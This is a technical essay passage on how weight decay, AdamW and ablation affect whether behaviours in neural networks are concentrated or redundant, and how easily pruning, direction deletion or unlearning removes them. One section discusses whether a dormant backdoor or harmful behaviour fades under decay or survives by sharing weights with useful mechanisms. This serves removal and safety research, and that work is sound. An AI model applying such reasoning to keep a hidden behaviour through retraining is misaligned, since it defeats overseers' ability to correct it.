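Low rank limits how many directions a behaviour uses, where a direction is a fixed pattern of activity across a layer's neurons. It doesn't limit how many neurons the pattern includes. If every neuron is included, adding a single channel to a matrix can change every weight in it.

This matters for the table of chains above. Suppose a network has three layers of weights, in which one input feeds eight neurons, each of these feeds all of the next eight, and those feed one output. If the eight weights at each end are 1/√8 and the 64 in the middle are 1/8, each of the 64 routes from input to output has strength 1/64, so the signal is 1. The squared weights in each layer add up to 1, so the total penalty is 3, the same as for a single chain. Eight separate chains would have a penalty of 6.

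Weight decay therefore doesn't always concentrate a behaviour in few neurons when L is 3. The eight separate chains incur a larger penalty because they use eight channels in the middle layer, whereas the dense network uses one. If neurons can share connections, decay penalises extra channels but not the spreading of one channel over any number of neurons. The dense network also withstands deletion much better than a single chain. It keeps 7/8 of the signal when one neuron is deleted, while the chain loses all of it.

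A behaviour of this kind is hard to remove by pruning individual neurons but easy to remove by deleting its direction from the neurons' combined output. Suppose two behaviours, A and B, use the same eight linear neurons. When A is active, every neuron outputs 1/√8. When B is active, the first four output 1/√8 and the last four output −1/√8. The next layer measures each behaviour by multiplying the outputs by that behaviour's pattern and adding up the results, which gives 1 for the active behaviour and 0 for the other.

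| Edit | Signal for A when A is active | Signal for B when B is active | False signal for B when A is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delete the first four neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Delete A's direction | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting A's direction means subtracting the part of the neurons' outputs that matches A's pattern, which can be done permanently by changing the outgoing weights. Each neuron serves both behaviours equally, so the behaviours are completely entangled by the weight-based definition. But their directions are at right angles, so they can be separated perfectly. A behaviour that resists the deletion of neurons may therefore still be removable by other edits.

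Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori showed by merging networks that trained networks can store behaviours like this. They trained two ReLU networks on tasks whose inputs were at right angles to each other, then added their weights. After enough training, the combined network did nearly as well on each task as the network trained for it. Subtracting one network's weights from the sum would remove its task exactly, but deleting neurons could damage both tasks.

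Merging depended on weight decay, which shrinks what is left of each network's random starting weights. Those remnants would otherwise disturb the other task. When decay was too weak, or when the two tasks used similar inputs but different labels, the merged network did much worse. In the version published in 2026, Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori claim the theoretical result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and for deep linear networks.

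Removing a direction requires finding it, and someone editing an ordinary model has no separate copy of the behaviour's weights to subtract. Low rank also makes behaviours harder to separate. A matrix of rank 10 has room for only 10 directions at right angles to one another. If 50 behaviours pass through it, some of their directions must overlap, and deleting one will affect others. Strong decay can therefore leave fewer directions to remove but more overlap between them.

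### The entanglement theorem with the nuclear norm

The entanglement theorem in *Memorization Sinks* covers training without weight decay from a special starting point, so its proof appropriately compares Frobenius norms. But Ghosal and colleagues trained their language models with weight decay, choosing its strength from values between 0.00001 and 0.1. In the theorem's two-layer network, decay on both layers would penalise the nuclear norm instead.

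The proof then no longer works. The separable solution's one new channel, of strength D, adds D to the nuclear norm. The entangled solution's k + 1 smaller increases together add at most

(k + 1) × D/(k + 1) = D

The bound allows both solutions to have the same penalty, so it cannot rule out the separable one. Splitting the change over many channels does not reduce the penalty when the penalty is just the sum of the channels' strengths.

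With three layers the comparison is reversed. The cheapest three-layer network costs 3 × s^(2/3) for each channel of strength s, as a chain does. Suppose that k is 10, D is 2, all ten original channels have strength 0.04, and the entangled solution makes the largest increases that its definition allows. The sum of squares then rises by these amounts:

| What decay penalises | Separable solution | Entangled solution |
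|---|---|---|
| The product as a single matrix | 4 | 0.51 |
| Two layers | 4 | 4 |
| Three layers | 4.8 | 8.4 |

These comparisons don't settle what a linear network would learn because, as the previous section showed, an entangled solution of this kind usually doesn't fit the data. Fitting every training example exactly determines what the matrix does in every direction that the inputs use, and leaves it free only in directions that no input uses. Setting that free part to zero can't raise any singular value, so the solution that does this has both the smallest Frobenius norm and the smallest nuclear norm of all those that fit. The same solution is best with three or more layers.

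When training leaves some outputs unspecified, depth can change whether weight decay concentrates a behaviour. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs. The data require both outputs to be 1 for the first input. For the second input, they require the first output to be 1 but leave the second output unspecified, so one entry of the input-output matrix is missing. A penalty on the squared entries of a single matrix sets the missing entry to 0, which gives two channels with strengths of about 1.62 and 0.62. The nuclear norm is smallest when the missing entry is 1, which gives a single channel of strength 2.

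The low-rank solution extends the pattern to a case absent from training, but it makes all four responses depend on one channel. Deleting that channel to remove one response would remove the other three. Weight decay on two layers can therefore entangle behaviours by making them share a few channels, rather than by spreading one behaviour across many as the theorem suggests. Decay may not be necessary for this. *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (2022) cites several papers that found conditions under which gradient flow alone reaches the smallest nuclear norm in matrix factorisation, which builds a matrix as a product of others.

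## What does weight decay do to behaviours in networks as they are really trained?

The last two sections treated weight decay as a penalty on the sum of squared weights. That description is exact for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, a different rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Under AdamW, weight decay does not favour the same solutions as the squared penalty, and much of its practical effect comes from changing how fast the network learns.

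### The AdamW update

For each weight w, AdamW keeps a running average m of the weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. At each step it replaces w with

w − ηλw − η × m/(√v + ε)

where η is the step size (or learning rate), λ is the strength of decay, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term ηλw is the weight decay. The division in the last term removes the gradient's scale. If all of a weight's gradients were a thousand times larger, m and √v would both be a thousand times larger, and the weight would move just as far.

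AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, so decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, ηλ, at each step. If the squared penalty were part of the loss, Adam would divide its gradient by a running estimate of each weight's gradient size, and the fraction would vary between weights.

This changes the outcome when inputs have unequal strengths. In the earlier example, one neuron has strength 4, nine have strength 1, and their weighted sum must equal 1. Plain gradient descent moves the strong neuron's weight four times as far as the others. Under AdamW the division cancels this difference (if ε is negligible), so all ten weights move by the same amount. Decay gradually removes any initial differences between them, so they all end up at 1/13, or about 0.077.

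| | Squared penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Strong neuron's contribution | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Signal left after deleting that neuron | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Deletions needed to stop the recital | 1 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | about 2.4 | about 6.8 |

AdamW can also remove the preference for concentration in deep networks. Suppose eight chains, each with three positive weights, together produce a signal that starts out too small. In sign descent, an idealised version of AdamW, every weight moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss. All 24 weights therefore rise and fall together, and decay again removes their differences. They end up at about 0.5, which gives each chain a strength of 1/8. Their squares sum to 6, twice the total for the single chain that a squared penalty favours. Under plain gradient descent, decay can remove a weak chain because its gradients are very small, but sign descent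 moves its weights by the same amount as those of a strong chain.

Both results assume a single training example. In a real network, thousands of other texts produce gradients for the same weights. These gradients enlarge √v, so the text with the phone number moves a heavily used weight less than a lightly used one. Going only by the formula, AdamW might therefore tend to store a behaviour in weights that other behaviours use little, which would reduce entanglement.

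### A cap on the largest weight

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a more general result about where AdamW can converge. They assumed that it computes each gradient on the whole training set, that v averages over at least as many steps as m, and that the learning rate never rises but has an infinite sum over all steps. Under these assumptions, if the weights converge, their limit satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising the loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

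The cap is the size at which weight decay balances the gradient term. Decay pulls a weight of size |w| towards zero by ηλ|w| per step, and the gradient term can push it outward by only about η per step on average. The two are equal when |w| is 1/λ, so the cap is 10 at the common setting of λ = 0.1.

A cap on the largest weight forces a behaviour to spread out only if the behaviour needs more signal than one weight can supply at the cap. With a cap of 10 and inputs of 1, a signal of 25 would need at least three weights, but one weight of 1.0 can produce the phone number alone. Below the cap, Xie and Li's theorem allows one weight of 1.0 as well as ten of 0.1, so the equal weights in the table above come from the path that AdamW takes.

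Xie and Li tested the cap on a two-layer transformer with decay of 1 and 2, which set the caps at 1 and 0.5. The largest weight stayed within the cap when the two running averages, m and v, covered similar numbers of steps, but not at AdamW's default settings, where v covers far more steps than m. They also think training is unlikely to reach the cap when gradients are very noisy, because noise enlarges √v and weakens the outward push. Language models train on small random batches of text, so the cap probably affects few of their weights.

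### Decay as a higher learning rate

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activity to a standard size. If such a layer directly follows a set of weights, doubling or halving all of them leaves the output unchanged. Training can therefore make the sum of squares arbitrarily small by scaling every weight down, whether one weight carries the behaviour or ten do. This means decay can't favour sharing by penalising the total size of the weights.

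Shrinking the weights still affects how fast they change direction. If a list of weights has length 10, a sideways training step of length 0.1 changes its direction by about 1%. If decay has reduced the length to 5, the same step changes the direction by about 2%. Researchers call this relative speed the effective learning rate, which for updates of a fixed size is the learning rate divided by the length of the weights.

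D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, credit this explanation to earlier work on networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of their weights. They tested whether the explanation also holds for transformers, which don't have this property exactly. They trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, at decay strengths of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the runs with decay reached a lower training loss. They then trained the model without decay, but adjusted the learning rate throughout so that the effective learning rate matched that of a run with decay. The loss followed the same curve as in that run from start to finish.

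The match required 32-bit numbers. In the less precise 16-bit format that developers normally use to save time and memory, the runs without decay broke down partway through training, so decay also helps keep training stable. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that decay is seldom useful as a direct penalty on weights.

This weakens the argument that weight decay must spread behaviours out because it penalises large weights, but it doesn't refute it, since two networks can have the same loss and store their behaviours differently. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers with different learning rates. The runs ended with the same training loss and the same total weight size, and therefore the same squared penalty, but they made different numbers of errors on new images. The final loss and penalty therefore aren't enough to identify the solution a network has found.

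### Does decay erase a behaviour that training never uses?

Some people argue that weight decay should also erase behaviours that were learned earlier and no longer help with the training data. If a behaviour never runs during training, its weights don't affect the loss, so no gradient counteracts the decay. By this argument, a dormant backdoor would fade even if nobody found it.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, each AdamW step multiplies a weight by 1 − 0.00003 = 0.99997 if no gradient counteracts the decay. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of the weight remains (0.99997^100,000). Most training runs lower the learning rate over time. If it falls along a cosine curve from 0.0003 to a tenth of that, it averages 0.000165, and about 19% of the weight remains after the same number of steps.

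Spreading a behaviour across many weights doesn't protect it from weight decay, because decay shrinks all the weights at once. The table shows how long the phone-number signal takes to fall to the threshold of 0.5 at the constant learning rate.

| Arrangement | Starting signal | Steps until the recital stops |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1.0 | 1.0 | about 23,100 |
| Ten weights of 0.1 | 1.0 | about 23,100 |
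| Ten copies of 1.0 | 10.0 | about 99,900 |
| One chain of three weights of 1.0 | 1.0 | about 7,700 |

A behaviour split across ten weights can withstand the deletion of four, but weight decay shrinks it exactly as fast as a behaviour stored in a single weight. Full backup copies last longer because their combined signal starts larger and takes longer to fade. A behaviour that depends on a chain of three weights fades three times as fast because each weight shrinks.

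The usual objection is that weight decay may not erase a dormant behaviour, because its weights may also serve active behaviours whose gradients keep restoring them. In the clearest case, recalling a memorised phone number and doing arithmetic both depend on one weight of 1.0. Training on arithmetic keeps that weight at 1.0, so the network can still recall the phone number indefinitely.

But weight decay can still erode a behaviour that shares its weights with one still being trained. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), weights of 0.6 and −0.4 gave outputs of 0.2 and 1, and both weights affect the outputs for both texts. If training now continues on the first text only, its gradients always change the two weights by equal amounts, so they maintain the sum of 0.2 but not the difference of 1. After 100,000 steps at the settings above, the difference is about 0.05, and the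 weights are about 0.125 and 0.075. The first text still gives 0.2, but the second gives only 0.05.

Gradients therefore maintain particular combinations of weights against decay. In a linear model, continued training with slight decay removes everything except the smallest-weight fit to the data still in use, which is also the ideal unlearned model that Block and colleagues defined. A dormant behaviour survives only to the extent that the active behaviours imply it. This protection is weak in a linear model but could be much stronger in a language model, where the same non-linear mechanism may be useful in training and harmful in some situation that training never includes. Decay can't remove the harmful behaviour unless the network has another way to produce the useful one.

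Another objection is that the dormant part might not always be in the same place. Suppose a network works like an interpreter, with repeated units that each carry out one line of an internal program. If earlier lines include a loop, the unit that runs the next line depends on how many times the loop repeats. A check for some rare condition could then run in different units on different inputs, using weights that other lines need all the time. Such a check would have no weights of its own for decay to erase. However, the network would still have to store the program somewhere, and decay would affect any part of the program that never helps with the training data. It is also unclear why training would produce such an arrangement.

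### How fast do memorised test questions disappear?

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, came closest to testing this argument on a language model. They asked whether a model that saw benchmark questions during training would still have an unfair advantage on them at the end. They trained a model with 124 million weights on web text and, for part of the run, mixed in benchmark questions, some of them 144 times. They then continued training on ordinary text and compared the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on 10,000 similar questions it had never seen.

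After training on a further 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments), the model still did better on the inserted questions at every level of repetition. After 12.5 billion, the advantage had gone, even for questions repeated 144 times. New text was important for this, because when Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage in the model's loss on those questions shrank but never disappeared.

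They then continued training the contaminated model with four strengths of weight decay, keeping everything else the same. Stronger decay made it forget much faster. Their plot of forgetting covers 120 steps for the strongest decay and 62,500 for a decay of 0.1.

To relate this to the shrinkage of the weights, Bordt and colleagues wrote the final weights as a sum of the starting weights and all later gradient updates, each multiplied by the decay since it was made. The multiplier for an update at step t is

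(1 − η₍t+1₎λ) × (1 − η₍t+2₎λ) × … × (1 − η₍T₎λ)

where T is the last step. Forgetting always ran ahead of this multiplier, and it happened without decay as well. New training evidently overwrites old behaviours in addition to decay wearing them away. A small multiplier doesn't guarantee that nothing remains, though, since an early update also influences all the updates after it.

Larger models also forget training examples. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions four times each into the training of OLMo-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points on average. After another 25,000 steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared. For Meta's much larger Llama 3 405B, they calculated from the training settings, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, that the multiplier for updates from the first tenth of the run had fallen to nearly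 zero by the end of training. A behaviour that appeared only in that part of the data would probably be gone unless later text renewed it. In their smaller models, questions repeated evenly throughout training left a stronger effect than questions concentrated at the beginning or the end.

These experiments show that decay helps remove memorised answers when training continues on other data. They don't show whether a network trained with more decay stores behaviours in a form that is easier or harder to remove, because all four runs started from the same contaminated model, with the behaviour spread over its weights in the same way. Bordt and colleagues measured how well the model answered the questions but not how quickly it would relearn the answers, so some of the knowledge could have remained in the weights. They warn that random strings and other unique information may behave differently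 from test questions.

### Do duplicates survive?

Grokking is a more direct test of what decay does to redundant mechanisms. In 2022 researchers found that small networks trained on modular arithmetic, such as adding hours on a clock face, answered all their training problems correctly many steps before their accuracy on new problems rose sharply. This delayed rise is called grokking. In the explanation that became standard in 2023, the network first memorises the answers, then gradually forms a general method, and finally weight decay removes the memorised answers.

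Before the network loses its memorised answers, it has two mechanisms, memorisation and a general method, that can each solve the training problems. Each is a backup for the other on those problems. But memorisation, unlike the general method, needs more weight for every additional problem. Once the general method is strong enough, the memorised answers lower the loss very little, and weight decay removes them.

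Grokking is therefore evidence that decay can eliminate a duplicate that adds a lot to the weight penalty, but it is weaker evidence about one that adds little. As shown earlier, a squared penalty would turn two identical single-layer copies into half-strength shares, with no backup. Decay also needs enough training steps to eliminate a duplicate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 1.0, a weight that only decay acts on halves in about 700 steps, compared with about 23,100 at the language-model settings above. Many language models finish training after only a few such halvings, so a duplicate that forms late may still be there at the end. A backup that has some other use may last even longer, which would help to explain the standby heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

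*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) examines when weight decay has to be present. Each of eight symbols stood for a fixed shuffling of 16 items, and Ali trained two-layer transformers to apply two shufflings in succession. The networks saw 70% of the possible pairs in training and were tested on the rest. Without weight decay, they memorised the training pairs and got only 15% of the others right.

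Ali then applied weight decay for 5,000 of the 20,000 training steps, setting its strength so that the total matched a run with weaker decay throughout.

| When decay was on | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 15% |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

Ali attributes this to memorising developing faster than the general method. Decay at the start shrinks both equally, whereas decay a little later reduces what the network has memorised and leaves errors for the general method to correct. The good result from decay in the last 5,000 steps suggests that even an established memorising mechanism can be displaced.

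However, the finer measurements don't fit this explanation well. Starting the decay window at step 400 instead of step 0 raised accuracy from 15% to 93%. The two windows share 4,600 of their 5,000 steps, so a lack of decay at the right time can't explain why the earlier one failed. Either decay during the first 400 steps must have done some harm, or a small change in timing must have changed the outcome. The decay also seems too weak. With the learning rate and strength that Ali gives, 5,000 steps shrink a weight with no gradient opposing the decay by only about 6%, which is too little to remove a mechanism by shrinkage alone. Either decay worked in some other way, or the code applied it more strongly than the published algorithm does. Most results average only three or four runs.

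Ali did not find the same effect in grokking. On modular arithmetic, networks learned the general method five times as fast with a well-chosen constant decay as with decay applied only during a window of training. This fits the older explanation, in which steady decay gradually weakens the memorised answers.

### Experiments that vary decay from the start

The best evidence on whether weight decay during training determines how a behaviour is stored would come from networks trained from scratch with different amounts of decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* trained language models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights in this way, then fine-tuned them (trained them briefly on a new task) to see how well they adapted. The twelve tasks included reasoning, commonsense questions and safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers.

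Models trained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning. On the reasoning tasks, the best value was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model trained on 140. At 140 tokens per weight, the models with decay of 0.3 and 1.0 predicted text slightly worse than the model with 0.1 before fine-tuning, but did better afterwards.

This suggests that more decay makes a network's behaviour easier to change by further training. Safety training is the task most similar to unlearning, since it tries to stop something the model would otherwise do. But a network that learns new tasks more readily may also relearn a removed behaviour more readily, so more decay could make unlearning easier both to achieve and to reverse.

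The study also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise the topic or mood of a text from a weighted sum of a layer's activity. At every layer, the probes were usually more accurate in models with more decay. Stronger decay also lowered the rank of the query-key product (see the previous section), by roughly half at a decay of 1.0.

Neither measurement shows how many components a behaviour needs. A probe reads a direction, so it can succeed whether the information is in one neuron or spread evenly over a thousand. If weight decay makes such directions clearer, it might make a behaviour easier to remove by deleting its direction, even if removing it by deleting neurons is no easier. But a successful probe shows only that the information is available at that layer, not that the network uses it to produce the behaviour.

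Image models show a related pattern. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* trained 64 small vision transformers on pictures of traffic signs under various settings and applied sparse autoencoders to them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. Weight decay affected the results more than any other setting. With weight decay below about 0.01, the autoencoder kept reusing the same small set of features, while stronger decay gave a more varied set. This might help someone find and delete a behaviour's direction. The result doesn't show how many of the model's own neurons or weights carry each feature, so a more varied set of features is not evidence that behaviours are more spread out.

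None of these results answers the question directly. That would require training networks that differ only in weight decay, then trying to prune, ablate or unlearn the same behaviour in each. There may be no published experiment of this kind. Changing λ alone would not be enough, because D'Angelo and colleagues showed that decay also changes the effective learning rate. A fair comparison would include a network trained without decay but with a matching effective learning rate. If its behaviours were as hard to remove as those of the network trained with decay, the cause would be the effective learning rate and not, for the most part, the preference for small weights.

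## What happens when one component is switched off?

Much of the evidence on redundancy in language models comes from ablating parts of already-trained models. These experiments can't isolate the effect of weight decay during training, but they show how much a trained model depends on any one part. Switching off an important component often does surprisingly little damage, though redundancy is only one possible reason.

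### How an ablation experiment runs

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more probable. Each attention head and each layer of neurons adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes the logits from the final total. In an ablation experiment, a researcher runs the model on a text and records the logit of the correct next token. The researcher then repeats the run with one component's output replaced, lets all later layers work from the altered total, and compares the two logits.

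Zero, the component's average output and its output on another text (resampling) can give different results. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and later layers treat a higher output as evidence for "true". On a true statement, the replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Neuron's output | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Full evidence for "true" |
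| Average over true and false statements | 2 | No evidence either way |
| Output on another true statement | 3 | Full evidence for "true" |
| Output on a false statement | 1 | Full evidence for "false" |
| Zero | 0 | Twice the evidence for "false" that a false statement gives |

Setting the neuron to zero in this example pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer than any real input would. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacements on one scale by subtracting the neutral value (2 in this case) from the replacement and dividing by half the gap between the true and false outputs. The result is 1 for the intact neuron, 0 for no evidence, −1 for the opposite evidence and −2 for zero ablation. If a neuron responds almost equally to a true statement and its false counterpart, the gap is small, and even a modest change from the neutral value gives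 a score far from 0. Two ablation studies of the same component can therefore disagree because they disturbed it by different amounts.

A component's total effect is the change in the logit when it is ablated. Its direct effect is the part of the logit that comes straight from its own output, which is what the logit would lose if the outputs of all later components stayed the same. In many cases the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also removes an input to later components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2. Changes in later components make up the other 0.3. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

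### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues reported backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a much larger model and, in *The Hydra Effect*, named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Their model, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, had 7 billion weights in 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its outputs with those it produced on 15 other prompts.

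In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more to the right answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late layers of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The paper also gives a figure of 92% for layer 23, which measures how closely the compensation tracked the size of the loss from prompt to prompt, not the share restored. Almost all the compensation at that layer came from neurons that suppressed the answer less. Early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, so later layers did not make up for losing them.

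Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so makes spare mechanisms useful. But the effect also appears in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, although it may strengthen the effect in other models. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training steps occasionally break components by accident, which would also make spare mechanisms useful, but they present this as conjecture.

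Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text, instead of whole layers on factual prompts. In several model families, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They also observed, without testing this systematically, that the models did not seem to compensate for the loss of heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token.

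### Compensation without a backup

Some self-repair is a by-product of normalisation, which rescales the residual stream just before the model computes its logits. Suppose one head contributes 1 towards the right answer, other components contribute 3, and unrelated content has length 3 at right angles to the answer. The total length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so after rescaling the answer's share is 4/5 = 0.8. Without the head, the length falls to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 and the share to 3/4.24 ≈ 0.71. If the model had still divided by 5, the share would have been 0.6. Normalisation therefore makes up more than half the loss, although the other components' outputs have not changed.

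Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalisation can cause self-repair on its own. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, it is the only step after the last layer's heads, yet ablating those heads still led to self-repair. In some cases, zeroing the output of a head that had been helping even raised the correct token's logit. Across several models, on the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation offset roughly 30% of the head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap many extreme values to calculate it.

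Self-repair can also occur when a later component stops suppressing the answer. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1.0, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3 because the neuron no longer subtracts anything. No component has taken over the head's function, and the head's net contribution was only 0.3 before the ablation, although the result looks like 70% repair.

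In the name task from GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair to two heads of this kind, which lower the logit of a name that earlier layers already favour. It found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. Rushing and Nanda also found suppressing neurons. For the head they studied in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed between prompts, so they are unlikely to be a fixed backup.

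Suppression is also routine in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the opposition weakened, and some early layers even pushed in the direction of the removed output.

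Patrawala and colleagues also followed the OLMo models through training and found that the opposition was absent early on and later grew stronger, despite weight decay. Weight decay therefore doesn't stop a network from using some weights to cancel the output of others. But this cancellation can't explain the original backup heads, which were found in GPT-2, one of the two model families without the pattern.

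### Why single ablations mislead

Ablating components one at a time can miss a backup completely. Suppose components A and B influence a signal in one of the following ways:

| Arrangement | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each contribute 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A contributes 1.0, B takes over if A fails | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A contributes 1.0, B then subtracts 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
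| B passes on A's signal of 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If components A and B back each other up, ablating either one alone leaves the behaviour intact, but ablating both removes it completely. The separate losses add up to 0, while the joint loss is 1.0. Adding the separate losses can also overestimate the joint loss. If B only passes on A's signal, ablating either one removes the behaviour, so the separate losses add up to 2.0, twice the joint loss.

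The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses. It is 0 for shared contributions, 1.0 for the backup and −1.0 for the chain. The suppressing pair also has a positive interaction, 0.7, because its separate losses of 0.3 and −0.7 sum to −0.4 and its joint loss is 0.3. A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that there is a backup. Removing B after A does further damage if B is a backup, but changes nothing if B is a suppressor.

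It also matters whether the researcher measures the signal or only checks whether the behaviour occurs. In the phone-number example with ten weights of 0.1, deleting one weight doesn't stop the recital, but deleting five does. The weights therefore seem to interact, even though each deletion removes exactly 0.1 of signal and no backup replaces it.

### Are the backup heads real?

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the backup heads in GPT-2 small by ablation. They measured the margin by which the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one. Ablating three heads that copy the right name to the output reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

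They then ablated the three main heads but held the backups at the outputs they had given in the intact model. This reduced the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had helped preserve the answer. The reduction was only about half the growth in the backups' direct contribution, which suggests that other components responded in turn. Normalisation did not cause the backups' response either. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model, the backups stood out more clearly from other heads.

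Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish an idle backup from a component that does nothing. They instead ablate the main heads and rank all the others by how much more damage removing each one then does. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing, when they ablated other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so particular heads back up particular other heads.

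The evidence beyond this task is weaker. In 12 tests on other prompts and groups of heads, the ranking agreed with measured repair more often than not in 11, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only about 0.12. The heads may also do more than serve as backups. Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, and suggest that several heads can do the same job, but the later ones normally don't need to because an earlier one already has.

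Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair occurs because later units were already opposing a component's signal, and oppose it less when it weakens. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they found one or two neurons on which judgements of true and false statements depend heavily, then weakened or reversed those neurons' signal in steps. They tracked 81 later units, mostly single neurons, whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The contributions of 68 changed linearly with the signal, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to it. If a unit had switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed constant and then jumped.

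If a unit's contribution changes in a straight line as the main signal weakens, the unit doesn't switch on suddenly, but it could still be a backup. Suppose the main signal has strength λ, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. A unit that contributes −0.5λ opposes the answer at first and ends up contributing nothing, so it is a pure suppressor. A unit that contributes 0.5 − 0.5λ adds nothing at first and ends up contributing 0.5, so it is a partial backup that comes in gradually. Both have the same slope, so slope alone can't distinguish them. Ahmad and colleagues also found a negative slope in seven heads of GPT-2 small, but Gong and colleagues' eight backups together supported the right name even before the ablation, so a release of opposition can't explain their whole response.

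### How much of the repair is backup?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of this repair on the same kind of name task in GPT-2 XL. They ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, and other parts of the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32, normalisation about 0.14, and changes in all remaining heads and neurons 0.51. The 0.51 is a net figure, and not all of it comes from heads that could retrieve the name alone.

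They also compared six Pythia models, which their developers trained on the same data in the same order. When ablation removed a direct contribution of 0.5, the model with 410 million weights restored 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the model with 12 billion weights restored only about 0.12.

Most of the small model's repair came from released suppression. Its suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 from the margin, compared with 0.2 in the largest model, so there was much more suppression to release. The largest model still had working backups. After a somewhat larger ablation, preventing its most responsive heads from adjusting increased the damage by 0.30. Its response was also spread over more heads, with 34 accounting for 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the 1-billion-weight model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the many changes in the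 large model cancel each other out, but they did not test this.

A larger network, with more weights to spare, did not repair itself better on this task, though the comparison covers only one kind of sentence. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) argues that the mechanism described in *Copy Suppression* can produce the Hydra effect only when the context contains redundant evidence for the answer.

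### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Some language models depend critically on individual weights. Yu and colleagues called these super weights and found them by looking for unusually large spikes in a network's activity. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the test by setting the listed weights to zero and confirmed that they were critical in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

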